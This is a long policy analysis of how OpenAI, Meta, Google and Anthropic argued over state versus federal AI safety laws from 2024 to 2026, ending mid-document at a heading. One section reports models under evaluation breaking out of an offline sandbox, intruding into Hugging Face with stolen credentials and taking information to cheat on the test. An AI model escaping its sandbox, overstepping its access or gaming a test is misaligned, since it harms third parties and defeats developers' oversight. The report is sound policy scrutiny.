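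When senators questioned him, Altman said it would be "disastrous" to require developers to vet their systems before release, and that he wanted "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, contrasted this with Altman's testimony two years earlier, when he had embraced calls for regulation. Cantwell asked the four witnesses whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology to support AI standards. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Cantwell Q&A* (2025), the executives from AMD, CoreWeave and Microsoft said yes, while Altman answered, "I don't think we need it. It can be helpful." Yet in March, Lehane had listed coordinating technical standards among the government's tasks. In the spring of 2025, then, OpenAI was asking for light regulation at both the state and federal levels, and it argued for federal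 authority without proposing how the federal government should use it.

### Deemed compliance

Lehane, by then OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote to Newsom on 11 August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature. In the letter, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (Lehane, 2025), he asked California to treat a frontier developer as meeting its requirements if the developer had signed a parallel framework, such as the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, or had made a safety agreement with a federal agency such as CAISI. He also asked the state to exempt smaller developers.

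OpenAI had announced a week earlier that it would sign the European code, and it already had a commitment with CAISI. Either would have met California's requirements from the first day. In exchange, Lehane offered only that OpenAI would be "excited to consider" being the first company to sign on to a California approach built this way.

Deemed compliance makes sense when the other framework requires at least as much as the state does. Lehane said the European code contained requirements similar to many that California was considering, which is a reasonable basis for accepting it. The case for accepting a CAISI agreement was weaker. OpenAI described its own commitment as one to evaluate its models' national-security capabilities, which neither gives the public a safety protocol nor protects employees who report problems. Lehane set no minimum content for the federal agreement, so a developer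 and an agency could have decided between themselves how much of California's law the developer had to follow.

He had also changed his view of European rules. In March he complained that some state laws were modeled on the EU's regulation of AI, but five months later he offered a European code as a substitute for a state law.

Lehane warned Newsom against creating a "California Environmental Quality Act (CEQA) for AI innovation". CEQA, a 1970 state law, requires public agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. In a post on the letter the next day, OpenAI (2025) argued that the law had made housing dramatically harder to build because its broader effects weren't well understood. The comparison fits a licensing system better than SB 53. CEQA can delay a project because an agency has to finish its review before building starts. SB 53 requires developers to publish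 and report information, but they don't need the state's approval to release a model.

On national security, Lehane repeated Kwon's point about federal expertise and added that some tests need access to sensitive information. On China, he wrote that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would gain from rules that burdened their American competitors with inconsistent standards. This version of the argument depends heavily on the inconsistency, and OpenAI's next position followed from that. If several states passed the same law, a developer could comply once, and the only remaining complaint would be the burden of that law.

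### Reverse federalism

Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. OpenAI supported the bill only after that, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Accounts differ on how far the company had opposed it. Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados tras el incidente* notes that the August letter never named SB 53, and therefore describes the later support as a change of emphasis. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, wrote that the company had lobbied against the bill. In any case, the letter's proposal would have excused OpenAI from California's requirements, which for the company would have been nearly as good as defeating the bill.

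After that, a national standard could come about in three ways. Congress could write one, but it had just struck the moratorium and had no replacement. The executive branch could try to clear away state laws, as Trump's December 2025 order set out to do. Nearly a year later, Broadband Breakfast listed an executive order, a legislative framework and a proposed agency statement among the main attempts, none of them a statute. The third way was for states to copy one another's laws until most large developers faced the same rules everywhere. OpenAI backed this approach and called it "reverse federalism."

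The company set out the idea on 2 June 2026. In OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a blueprint for federal legislation, the states go first. They write and refine a common set of rules, and Congress then adopts those rules for the whole country. OpenAI named SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as evidence that the states had begun to agree. It wanted a federal law to include at least:

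- evaluations of severe risks, with safeguards, and a justification of any risk that remains;
- published safety frameworks and transparency reports;
- an annual independent audit of each large frontier developer;
- reports of critical safety incidents involving deployed models;
- security for unreleased model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model;
- whistleblower protections;
- enforceable penalties, and no blanket exemption from liability for severe harms.

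OpenAI also wanted Congress to go beyond the state laws by making CAISI a permanent body. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, it would have to evaluate the most capable models before their public release. It could recommend safeguards but not approve or block a release, and if it missed a statutory deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

Reverse federalism would start with state laws and end with a federal ceiling on them. OpenAI wanted Congress, with "this comprehensive federal framework in place", to preempt state laws that regulate the same frontier safety risks. States would still regulate subjects such as youth protection, energy and environmental policy, and AI education. OpenAI (2026) repeated the condition the next day in its public policy agenda, where it also called frontier safety a matter of national security and public safety. Defining preemption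 by risk would make it broad. If a state required a safeguard against AI-enabled cyberattacks, federal law would displace it even if Congress had never considered that safeguard, because both laws would address the same risk.

The blueprint drew a cautious welcome from people who had criticized OpenAI. The blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, called it highly reasonable and possibly the minimum deal worth accepting, but worried about trading state laws for a federal one. Zvi argued that state laws are already compromises and that Congress would probably weaken them further. If Congress then preempted all state law on frontier risk and never returned to the subject, states could still pass bad AI laws but not the most important ones. Calvin, whose organization had sponsored SB 1047, was also wary of giving up the states' role.

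The Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, raised a more practical objection about timing. Congress can preempt state laws on the day it passes a bill, but there are not yet agreed methods for measuring several of the risks in the blueprint, or a set of certified assessors, and building them would take years. If preemption took effect first, the state laws would be gone before the federal system could work. OpenAI's condition avoids this gap if "in place" means that the federal rules are running, but the blueprint can also be read to mean only that Congress has passed them, in which case the gap could last for years.

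On 15 July, Lehane (2026) narrowed the states' role further in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*. He reduced the common rules to a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reports and independent audits, and wrote that provisions beyond these risked "policy creep" and a new patchwork. He argued that states should not manage significant national-security risks or carry out highly technical reviews, which federal experts with access to classified systems could do better. He also called the federal draft by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan a productive step. Roll Call had reported that the draft would preempt state laws for three years.

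### The Hugging Face attack and the request to amend SB 53

OpenAI disclosed six days later that its models had broken into another company's systems. It had been testing their hacking ability in an environment that was supposed to have no internet connection. According to Diario TI's account of OpenAI's preliminary report, the models got online through a previously unknown flaw in a server that supplied software packages. They then combined other flaws with login credentials to enter the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and took information that would help them cheat on the test. The models included GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion. Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts within days, The Next Web reported.

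In August, OpenAI also warned that its next model, Astra, might be able to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks on its own, and paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger controls.

SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report any of this. The law defines a critical safety incident narrowly. According to the law firm O'Melveny, the definition covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights, or loss of control of a model, if someone dies or is hurt as a result. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about, and cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception clause comes closest to what happened, but California said the attack did not meet the reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026), *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Wiener told Pho that the state should have stuck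 with his earlier, stricter bill.

In a LinkedIn post on 21 August, OpenAI called for California's SB 53 to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The amendments would require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, which OpenAI defined as conduct that could get past a third party's security controls and expose its confidential information. Developers would also have to strengthen cybersecurity throughout development so that a model could not defeat their own controls.

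This is the clearest case of an event changing OpenAI's policy. Its June blueprint had limited incident reports to deployed models, which would have excluded the Hugging Face attack, as SB 53 did. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI wanted duties on models that nobody outside the company had used. But the definition of an incident closely follows the Hugging Face attack, which had just embarrassed the company, and might exclude other dangerous conduct during training. For example, a model that sabotaged its developer's research would not necessarily affect a third party.

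The request was also hard to reconcile with Lehane's July warning. If California added monitoring duties and New York and Illinois did not, the three laws would differ because of a change OpenAI had requested. Lehane addressed this in September by writing that harmonization "does not mean freezing requirements in place". That is sensible, but it weakens the objection to policy creep, because any state that adds a duty can make the same argument.

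The request was unlikely to succeed immediately, because the legislative session ended on 31 August, ten days after the post. But SB 53 requires the state to review the law every year, so legislators can revisit it regularly. Calvin welcomed the request because the idea that a model can be dangerous before its release is still new to policymakers. Critics suspected that the extra costs would protect large companies from smaller rivals.

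### The four California bills

OpenAI went further on 9 September, when Lehane (2026) called for "mandatory, capability-based" national regulation in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* and urged Congress to act before it adjourned. He wrote that the states should keep raising their standards until then. He also endorsed four California bills that had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed all four.

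| Bill | What it does | Signed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets up a process for designating independent organizations to assess AI risks | 9 September 2026 |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors, with rules on independence and transparency | 9 September 2026 |
| SB 1119 | Requires risk assessments, independent audits and parental controls for companion chatbots that minors use | 10 September 2026 |
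| AB 1864 | Requires companies that make DNA to order, and makers of benchtop synthesis machines, to follow federal screening standards | 30 September 2026 |

Lehane admitted that OpenAI had not endorsed some of the bills in the past and said, without naming them, that it had reconsidered "in light of the recent jump in capabilities". SB 1119 was probably not the main one he had in mind, since OpenAI had written to Newsom in support of it on 28 August (OpenAI, *Senate Bill 1119*, 2026) and had said for months that states should protect young users. In *OpenAI supports California's bill to advance youth AI safety*, O'Leary (2026) had cited the lack of federal action as a reason for California to set the standard.

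Lehane announced his support for SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day Newsom signed them, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, so the endorsements could hardly have influenced the text or the votes. OpenAI's support for SB 315 in Illinois is better evidence of commitment, because the company listed the bill among the laws it supported in early June, before it became law, and the bill imposed a yearly audit on OpenAI itself. Lehane also said that the company supported independent audits in a Massachusetts bill that was still under consideration.

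Three of the four California laws mainly regulate parties other than OpenAI. SB 813 and AB 1405 cover organizations that assess AI systems, and AB 1864 covers biotechnology suppliers. The fourth, SB 1119, applies directly to ChatGPT. Legislators named it Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Pinterest both publicly supported the bill on the day Newsom signed it.

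SB 813 was the hardest bill for OpenAI to reconcile with its earlier argument because it concerns the technical assessments that Lehane had wanted federal experts to handle. In September he wrote that OpenAI still preferred federal assessments, since the federal government could set consistent standards for assessors' qualifications and their access to sensitive information. But without federal action, he said, California could "help establish the rules of the road".

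AB 1864 used another arrangement that Kwon's letter had not considered, in which a state makes a standard written by federal experts binding. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Gene synthesis equipment manufacturers and providers* (2026), a manufacturer could not make or sell benchtop machines in the state unless it followed a screening framework that a White House science committee had revised in September 2024. Lofgren and Eshoo had argued in 2024 that federal rules should control the physical tools of a weapon-maker. OpenAI regards the danger as a national-security matter, and it supported the state's enforcement of a federal standard for such tools. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1864*, the bill became law on the last day for Newsom to act.

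In August, OpenAI had asked for SB 53 to be extended to models still in training, but none of the four laws does this. Newsom left open the possibility of a special session on AI, according to CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks*, but his term ends in January 2027.

### What changed and what stayed

| Question | OpenAI in 2025 | OpenAI by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
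| Federal duties on frontier developers | A voluntary partnership | Mandatory rules |
| Testing before release | Altman called a requirement to vet systems "disastrous" | A mandatory CAISI evaluation, with no power to block release |
| Liability | Protection for companies that join the partnership | No blanket exemption for severe harms |
| State frontier safety laws | Preempt them, or count federal and European commitments as compliance | Support them and add to them until Congress acts |
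| Preemption | In exchange for joining the partnership | Once a comprehensive federal framework is in place |
| Who tests for national-security risks | Federal experts | Federal experts, with California's help on assessors in the meantime |

The jump in capabilities explains only part of this shift. It fits the August and September decisions, which came soon after the Hugging Face attack and the warning about Astra. But OpenAI had supported SB 53 since Newsom signed it, and it published the blueprint seven weeks before it disclosed the attack. OpenAI did cite capabilities in the blueprint, pointing to early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better AI systems. That is a reason to want stronger rules soon, but it doesn't explain why OpenAI would want them from the states, which it still thought unsuited to the most technical work.

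OpenAI more likely turned to the states because Congress had not acted. By September 2026 Lehane had abandoned Kwon's assumption that the country could wait for Congress, writing that the greater risk was "waiting too long" to take a first step. On timing, OpenAI now agreed with the position its former employees Saunders and Kokotajlo had taken two years earlier. The new position also served OpenAI's interest in uniform rules, because three large states had adopted similar laws and supporting them was the easiest way to keep them similar.

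OpenAI's argument about China changed more quietly. In 2025 Lehane had listed state laws among China's advantages. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint relied on export controls and computing capacity to protect the American lead, and in July Lehane complained that a patchwork of state laws would slow the building of a US-led "democratic AI stack". He now spoke of Chinese models mainly as a source of attacks. In August, The Next Web reported, he told the Guardian that the danger came from open-source models, many of them Chinese, that were only months behind the best closed ones, and that defenders would need superior models to fend them off. That is a reason to keep American developers ahead, but much less clearly a reason to oppose a state safety law, particularly one that requires developers to secure their own models.

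OpenAI still preferred a single federal framework, and the November 2026 elections left one possible but not certain. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) thought it unclear what shape AI legislation would take under the new Democratic majorities and expected that states might move faster than Congress. Lehane had guessed in August that a national law would come in the first part of 2027. If Congress enacts the federal floor that Trahan proposed for the FRONTIER Act, OpenAI will get mandatory national rules without the preemption it wanted in return, and California will be free to keep adding to SB 53.

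## Meta's and Google's case against state rules

Meta and Google both wrote to California officials against SB 1047 in June 2024, about two months before OpenAI did. According to *Big Tech and the little guy* (Korte and Gardiner, 2024), an issue of Politico's California newsletter, they had until then mostly let trade groups such as TechNet and the Chamber of Progress speak for them. Industry groups were already using a version of the argument that Kwon would make. In a letter of 8 May published by the software trade association SIIA (2024), a coalition told the state Senate's Appropriations Committee that the federal government was the appropriate body to deal with the issue. The passages reporters quoted from Meta's own letter are mostly about how the technology works.

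### Rob Sherman's letter

Rob Sherman, Meta's vice president and deputy chief privacy officer for policy, sent the five-page letter to Wiener, Newsom's staff and leading legislators on 25 June 2024. Meta had never before spoken out on state AI regulation. Sherman wrote that the company shared the goal of developing the most capable models safely, but that SB 1047 "fundamentally misunderstands" AI.

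Sherman argued that the bill would make a model's original developer liable for outcomes it had no means of preventing. A general-purpose model has no fixed use when its training ends, and other companies adapt it, connect it to their own software and sell the result. His objection is fair for most harms from AI products. If a bank uses a model to turn down loans unfairly, the bank knows far more about those decisions than the company that trained the model. But several of the harms in SB 1047 depend on what the model itself can do, whoever uses it. A model that can design a pathogen can do so inside any product that doesn't block the request, and its developer is best placed to discover that ability by testing.

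According to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*, Sherman objected to "creating a mandate to meet standards that don't exist". He wrote that there were no benchmarks for the safety testing in the bill, and that industry and governments were still working out which ones to use. Lofgren made a similar point six weeks later, and Newsom's veto message also complained that the bill lacked an evidentiary basis. This objection therefore found more support in Sacramento than Kwon's appeal to federal expertise, although nothing shows that Newsom took it from Meta.

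This argument is awkward for Meta, though, because it can't withdraw a model whose weights it has published. A company that sells access to a closed model can do so if a dangerous ability turns up after launch. If nobody can test reliably, that is a reason to delay both a testing mandate and releases that can't be undone, but Sherman argued only for delaying the mandate.

Sherman also wrote that the bill would discourage "a key avenue for small businesses and startups to compete". Wiener answered the same day: "It doesn't cover startups. It doesn't ban open sourcing." Both of Wiener's statements are true, but Sherman was describing an indirect effect. Understanding AI's *A California bill could seriously limit open-weight AI models* explained that many startups build on open-weight models because they cannot afford to train their own. Those startups would suffer if Meta stopped releasing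 its models. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, went much further in June, asking whether the bill would "spell the end of the Californian technology industry", The Nation (2024) reported. Sherman's argument is easier to defend, but it depends on whether the bill's duties would have kept Meta from publishing weights.

### Duties that continue after release

A company with a closed model runs it on computers it controls, and customers send requests over the internet. The company can refuse a request, log it, suspend the customer, fix a flaw or take the model offline. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run a private copy, and the developer sees none of the requests. The developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone switch. Users can also train their copy further, which can remove its tendency to refuse dangerous requests. By August 2024 people had downloaded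 Meta's Llama models more than 300 million times, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024).

If a shutdown duty had applied to every copy, Meta could have obeyed it only by never releasing the weights. A duty to prevent downstream harm is less absolute, but it makes the developer responsible for what strangers do with its model. The AI Alliance, a coalition that includes Meta and IBM, wrote in an open letter that companies have little or no control over a model once someone else has downloaded it, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill*. Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* said an early version of the bill would have required a developer to certify its model against harm by any user of any app built on it.

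Groups with less at stake than Meta agreed. On 8 August Mozilla (2024), which makes the Firefox browser, wrote to Wiener with Hugging Face and EleutherAI, a group that develops open models. They compared a model to a word processor, whose maker cannot guarantee that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. They wanted the law to divide responsibility according to what each party could do to prevent harm, and they singled out the duty to give "reasonable assurance" about modified versions of a model. The comparison works for control over users but not for the danger. SB 1047 was about models that give people dangerous help they could not easily find elsewhere, and a word processor gives a kidnapper no such help.

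The bill already addressed part of this objection, since its shutdown duty did not cover downloaded copies. The August change from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care" addressed more of it, and probably mattered more to Meta than to rivals with closed models. After the change, Meta would have had to answer only for its own precautions, rather than vouch for what strangers might do with altered copies.

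Meta would still have had duties over modified copies of its Llama models, because the bill kept the original developer responsible for any fine-tuning that cost less than $10 million. Removing a model's refusals costs far less than that. The threshold protected small companies from the bill, but it left Meta responsible for what most of them, and most criminals, might do to a Llama model.

The amendments did not satisfy the bill's critics. The AI Alliance said in its statement on a possible veto that the concerns it had raised in May remained. In a letter to Newsom, the technology trade group NetChoice (2024) and its co-signers wrote that no amendment could fix a bill that "regulates model development instead of misuse".

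Regulating misuse rather than developers is probably enough for fraud or harassment, but it does much less to prevent mass-casualty attacks. Murder is already a crime, and an additional AI offense is unlikely to deter someone planning an attack with a downloaded model. By the time the police can act, the harm may have happened. The developer can act earlier by testing the model before release, including a copy with its safeguards removed, and keeping the weights private if the results are bad.

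Sherman was right that a reasonable-care rule burdens open-weight developers more, because they have to take almost all of their precautions before release. But the lack of control that makes the duty harder for Meta also makes mistakes harder to correct, and an exemption for open models would have covered the releases that developers can least repair. The objection is a good argument for the August amendments but a weaker one for having no duty at all.

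### Open models and competition with China

Meta linked open models to national strength before it wrote to Wiener. In March 2024, it filed comments with the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency that was studying open-weight models (Meta, 2024). The company reported that departments across the US government were building tools on its Llama 2 model. Its main warning, as summarized by The Decoder, was that restrictions on open releases would undermine American interests and let other countries take the lead. Meta wanted developers to decide how openly to release each model.

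In November 2024, Nick Clegg, a senior Meta executive, predicted that one open-source AI standard would spread around the world, much as Android did for phones, and that China would supply it if the United States did not (Fortune, 2024). A few days earlier, Reuters had reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used a year-old version of Llama to build ChatBIT, a tool for processing intelligence. This doesn't contradict Clegg's prediction, since a country can gain influence from a standard that its rivals also use. But his argument omits the fact that publishing a model to compete with China also gives China the model.

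The company repeated the argument in its March 2025 submission for the White House's AI Action Plan, now with DeepSeek as the example. According to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*, Meta called open models "essential for the U.S. to win the AI race against China" and warned that export controls on them would let companies like DeepSeek set the world's standard and embed "authoritarian values" in it. The article's author, who disclosed that his partner works at Anthropic, noted that the submission did not mention the Chinese military's use of Llama or include the word "safety".

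Export controls are federal, so Meta's argument about China was aimed at Washington at least as much as at the states, and it would count equally against a federal law that discouraged open releases. In its submission, Meta treated state rules as a separate and more ordinary problem. PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want* summarized that part as a warning that fragmented state rules would raise compliance costs and stifle innovation. In its round-up of the submissions, Just Security, a law and policy site, named Google, OpenAI and the Business Roundtable as explicit supporters of federal preemption. It did not name Meta, but the round-up may not have been complete, and a few months later Bloomberg Government listed Meta among the companies that wanted the moratorium.

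Ion Stoica, a Berkeley professor and co-founder of the AI company Databricks, told The Markup in August 2024 that if SB 1047 passed, foreign open models, probably Chinese, would overtake American ones within a year. He said three of the six best open models were already Chinese, by a ranking method he had helped devise. Newsom vetoed the bill, so the prediction can't be tested. Meta later moved away from open models even without the bill. Griffin and Wagner, in *5 key takeaways from Mark Zuckerberg's 6,500-word manifesto on AI*, report that over the year or so before August 2026 the company had put more effort into models it could keep proprietary and charge for. They attribute this shift, which Sherman had feared regulation would cause, to commercial motives.

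Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, partly reversed this on 10 August 2026. Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a family of models small enough to run on a laptop, and promised to publish those of the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2. In an accompanying essay, Zuckerberg again argued that American open models must compete with Chinese ones and asked Washington to remove the "hurdles" in their way, according to *Meta launches new open-weight AI models, as Mark Zuckerberg knocks U.S. ‘restrictions’* (Nolan, 2026). He went into most detail about restrictions on training data, which foreign developers largely escape. He opposed blocking Americans from using foreign open models.

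Zuckerberg also objected to the concentration of power, writing that it was "inherently problematic" to think AI so dangerous that only a few institutions should control it. This argument for open models can conflict with the one about China. If wide access is good because it spreads power, it is good even when Chinese companies provide it, whereas if the aim is American leadership, Meta's models matter mainly because they are American.

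### Google and a single national framework

Alice Friend, Google's head of AI and emerging technology policy, wrote to Assembly members and the Newsom administration about SB 1047 in June 2024. Friend argued that the bill would hold back innovation without doing much about known risks, Korte and Gardiner reported. Google also claimed that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for developing and deploying AI, according to The Markup. The European Union had already adopted its own AI rules by then. The Markup also noted that Google, Meta and Microsoft said little in their letters about the bill's whistleblower protections. Google declined to comment on those protections.

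Google set out its position on state law more fully on 13 March 2025, the day Lehane sent OpenAI's proposals to the White House. In its *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), Google asked the administration to support federal preemption of state laws "that affect frontier AI models". In a blog post on the submission, it called for an end to a "chaotic patchwork of state-level rules on frontier AI development". Google argued that fragmented rules would slow AI development, that frontier models were "properly a federal prerogative", and that one national framework could protect security while letting companies innovate. It wanted a national approach to privacy for the same reason.

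In March 2025, six months before SB 53 became law, most state rules on frontier AI were still only bills. TechTarget's *Google, OpenAI target state laws in AI action plan* counted only a handful of states with comprehensive AI laws, including Colorado, California and Utah. Google could reasonably want to prevent a patchwork before it formed, but it did not support its request with cost figures. The word "affect" was also broad, since a state law on hiring bias or on chatbots for children affects a frontier model when an employer or an app uses one.

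Google described what the federal government should do in more detail than Kwon had in 2024. Under its proposal, the Commerce Department would develop voluntary evaluations for the major risks, write guidelines on security and responsible scaling, and help build a private industry of evaluators. The government would keep its own ability to test models in areas where it has unique expertise, such as CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. It would also research ways to make a model's safeguards tamper-proof, which Meta would need in order to release powerful weights safely. Google also asked for an international norm of "home government" testing, so that a model evaluated in its own country would not need another evaluation abroad. It was asking foreign governments for the same uniformity it had demanded of the states.

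All the testing in this plan is voluntary. Google asked the government to resist mandatory disclosures that reveal trade secrets or help attackers get around safeguards, and wrote that developers should not "bear responsibility for misuse by customers or end users". It argued that whoever has the most control over a step should be liable for it, which is close to what Mozilla had proposed and to Sherman's complaint.

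The principle helps Google less than it helps Meta. Google keeps its most advanced models closed, so it can monitor and refuse requests made through its own services and cut off users. By its own test, it should carry some responsibility for those requests. Its position makes more sense when another company builds a product on Google's model and deals with the customers itself, and the submission concentrated on those cases. Platformer interpreted the position more harshly, as Google not wanting to be held responsible if someone used a future version of its Gemini model to create a new pathogen.

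### The three companies compared

| Question | OpenAI, August 2024 | Meta, 2024–2025 | Google, 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main ground | Federal agencies have the expertise on national security | Developers can't control open models after release, and agreed tests don't exist | Frontier models need one national set of rules |
| Would a strict federal law meet the objection? | Yes | No | Partly: it would settle the patchwork, but not Google's objections to liability and broad disclosure |
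| Place of China in the argument | A patchwork could cost the United States its lead | Limits on open models would let Chinese ones become the world standard | Little: Google wrote of a "global AI competition" and discussed China mainly in connection with patents |

Congress could have met Kwon's stated objection to SB 1047 by passing the same bill. Meta would have had nearly the same complaints about a federal version, because federal testers had no agreed benchmarks either and the federal government can't recall a model once people have downloaded it. Meta's argument is therefore the least useful of the three as a case for preemption, although it addresses SB 1047's requirements most closely. Google, like OpenAI, cited federal expertise on weapons, but its demand for uniform rules doesn't depend on the national-security argument, since it made the same demand about privacy.

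The difference affects the choice between a federal floor and a ceiling. A company that wants uniform rules needs a ceiling, but one worried about open models would gain from a ceiling only if the federal rule were lenient on open releases. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning is compatible with either, provided that states don't take on the technical work.

### After SB 1047

Meta's and Google's March 2025 submissions came before three state laws, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, and before the FRONTIER Act. The preemption Google requested would have displaced all three state laws, and so would the moratorium that Meta reportedly wanted. These positions are evidence of what each company thought about preemption in 2025, but they don't establish whether it supported or opposed any of the three laws. A company can want a federal override and still accept a particular state law in the meantime, as OpenAI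 did with SB 53.

By August 2026 Zuckerberg favored something closer to the voluntary federal model than to the mandatory CAISI evaluations that OpenAI had proposed in June. According to Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Just Published a 6,500-Word Essay on AI*, he wanted the government to work more closely with developers before a launch but did not want a fixed review period. He also gave Meta's board more say over what counts as safe.

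President Trump signed an executive order in June 2026 that set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models for national-security risks before their release, according to Citizen Digital's *Meta releases new AI model as Zuckerberg lays out vision*. But in early August the administration told developers it would not include open-weight models in the voluntary tests, according to two unnamed sources in Michael West Media's *Meta wants lower AI barriers as it launches new model*. If the sources were right, Kwon's premise that federal experts would handle the national-security risks did not hold for open-weight models, leaving state laws as the main source of binding safety duties for companies that publish their weights.

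## Anthropic's qualified support for state laws and its opposition to the moratorium

On 21 August 2024, the day Kwon wrote to Wiener, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Newsom about the same bill. Amodei accepted the first part of Kwon's argument, writing that catastrophic AI risks relate to national security and that the federal government might in theory handle them best. But he doubted that Congress would act in time and judged that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic has reasoned in roughly this way ever since, though in October 2026 a leaked draft bill of its own made some of its allies doubt it.

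### The amendments Anthropic wanted

A month earlier, Anthropic had not supported SB 1047. In a letter on 23 July to Buffy Wicks, chair of the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic's state and local policy lead, Hank Dempsey, promised that the company would support the bill if legislators made all the changes he listed (Anthropic, 2024). If they made only some, it might or might not support the bill.

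Dempsey wanted to keep what he called the bill's "safety core", the idea that large developers should have a written safety plan, tell the public the truth about it, and have some incentive to make it work. His main objection was that the state could sue a company for large penalties over an inadequate plan before anyone had been hurt. He argued that nobody yet knew what an adequate plan looked like. Anthropic had spent months writing its own, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which requires stronger safeguards as models become more dangerous, and still found many ambiguities when it first applied the policy to a product. He argued that a state agency with no experience of building models could easily require the wrong things.

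Under Dempsey's alternative, each developer would decide what went into its plan. The state could act before a disaster only if a company failed to publish or follow a plan, lied about it, or created an imminent catastrophic risk. After a disaster, a court would ask whether the plan had fallen short of best practice in a way that contributed to the harm. If it had, the developer would share liability even when someone else had misused the model.

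He defended that rule by contrasting a model with a laptop. No court would hold a laptop maker responsible for a terrorist who planned an attack on one, because the maker has no realistic way to prevent it. A developer can train a model to refuse, so it has a duty to look for catastrophic uses and take reasonable steps against them. The same reasoning undercuts the word-processor comparison that Mozilla and its co-signers made in August. The argument is weaker for open-weight models, because users can train the refusals out.

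Deterrence is weak protection against mass-casualty harms because a company can't pay for more damage than it is worth, and a lawsuit can't undo a pandemic. Dempsey saw an advantage in letting developers who doubted the risks choose not to guard against them, "at their own peril", but much of the peril would fall on other people.

Unlike Kwon, Dempsey never asked California to leave regulation of frontier models to the federal government. He appealed to federal authority on only two narrow points. He thought the rule that computing providers identify their large customers duplicated federal requirements, and he wanted the definition of critical harm to exclude lawful military and intelligence operations because foreign and defense policy are federal responsibilities.

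Legislators made some of his changes in August:

| Change Anthropic sought | Result in the amended bill |
|---|---|
| No penalties for an inadequate plan before harm occurs | Mostly made: penalties only where harm had occurred or was imminent, but the Attorney General could still seek an injunction earlier |
| Courts weigh the quality of the safety plan when they decide whether a developer took reasonable care | Made |
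| No Frontier Model Division | Made, though the Government Operations Agency took over its main tasks |
| No perjury penalty | Made |
| Secure storage in place of deleting a model's weights as a remedy | The bill no longer mentioned deletion |
| Fifteen days to report a safety incident | Not made: the deadline stayed at 72 hours |
| No identity checks on large computing customers | Not made |
| Narrower whistleblower protections | Not made |

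### Amodei's letter to Newsom

Amodei, writing for Anthropic (2024), placed the amended bill "halfway between our suggested version and the original bill". He liked that it would require every large developer to adopt a safety plan and be honest about it, since some had adopted none and others had been vague. It would also tie a developer's liability to the quality of its plan, giving it a reason to invest in the science of reducing risk.

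Amodei expected the cost of compliance to be manageable for companies like Anthropic and said the amendments had greatly reduced his worry that the bill would hinder innovation. Kwon warned on the same day that it would slow innovation. Anthropic would have had the same duties as OpenAI, so Amodei's estimate is good evidence that a large developer could meet them, but weaker evidence that smaller companies could.

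His remaining doubts were mostly about enforcement. The Government Operations Agency could still shape the mandatory audits, and if it did so badly, they might neglect the most important safety questions. Auditors would also have to judge whether a developer had met vague standards such as "reasonable care". Amodei thought the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred could lead to overreach, and he repeated the complaints in the last three rows of the table. He thought these burdens would be manageable if the state used its powers with restraint. He told Newsom that he wasn't certain the benefits outweighed the costs, and he didn't ask him to sign the bill.

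Amodei's view of state and federal action depended on timing. He thought AI systems might enable serious misuse in biology and cyberattacks in as little as one to three years, and he feared that Congress wouldn't act in that time. More than two years later, Congress had still passed no comprehensive AI law.

He also answered the claim about federal expertise, arguing that the AI Safety Institute would probably publish guidance on national-security risks, based on its work with developers including Anthropic, and that California could use that guidance in its own rules. A state doesn't need its own weapons experts if the federal ones publish what they learn, though this doesn't work for anything they have to keep classified.

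Amodei wrote in the letter that much stricter rules, with detailed requirements like those for aircraft, might make sense in as little as two or three years, once best practices were better established. He proposed such a system less than two years later.

### The essay against the moratorium

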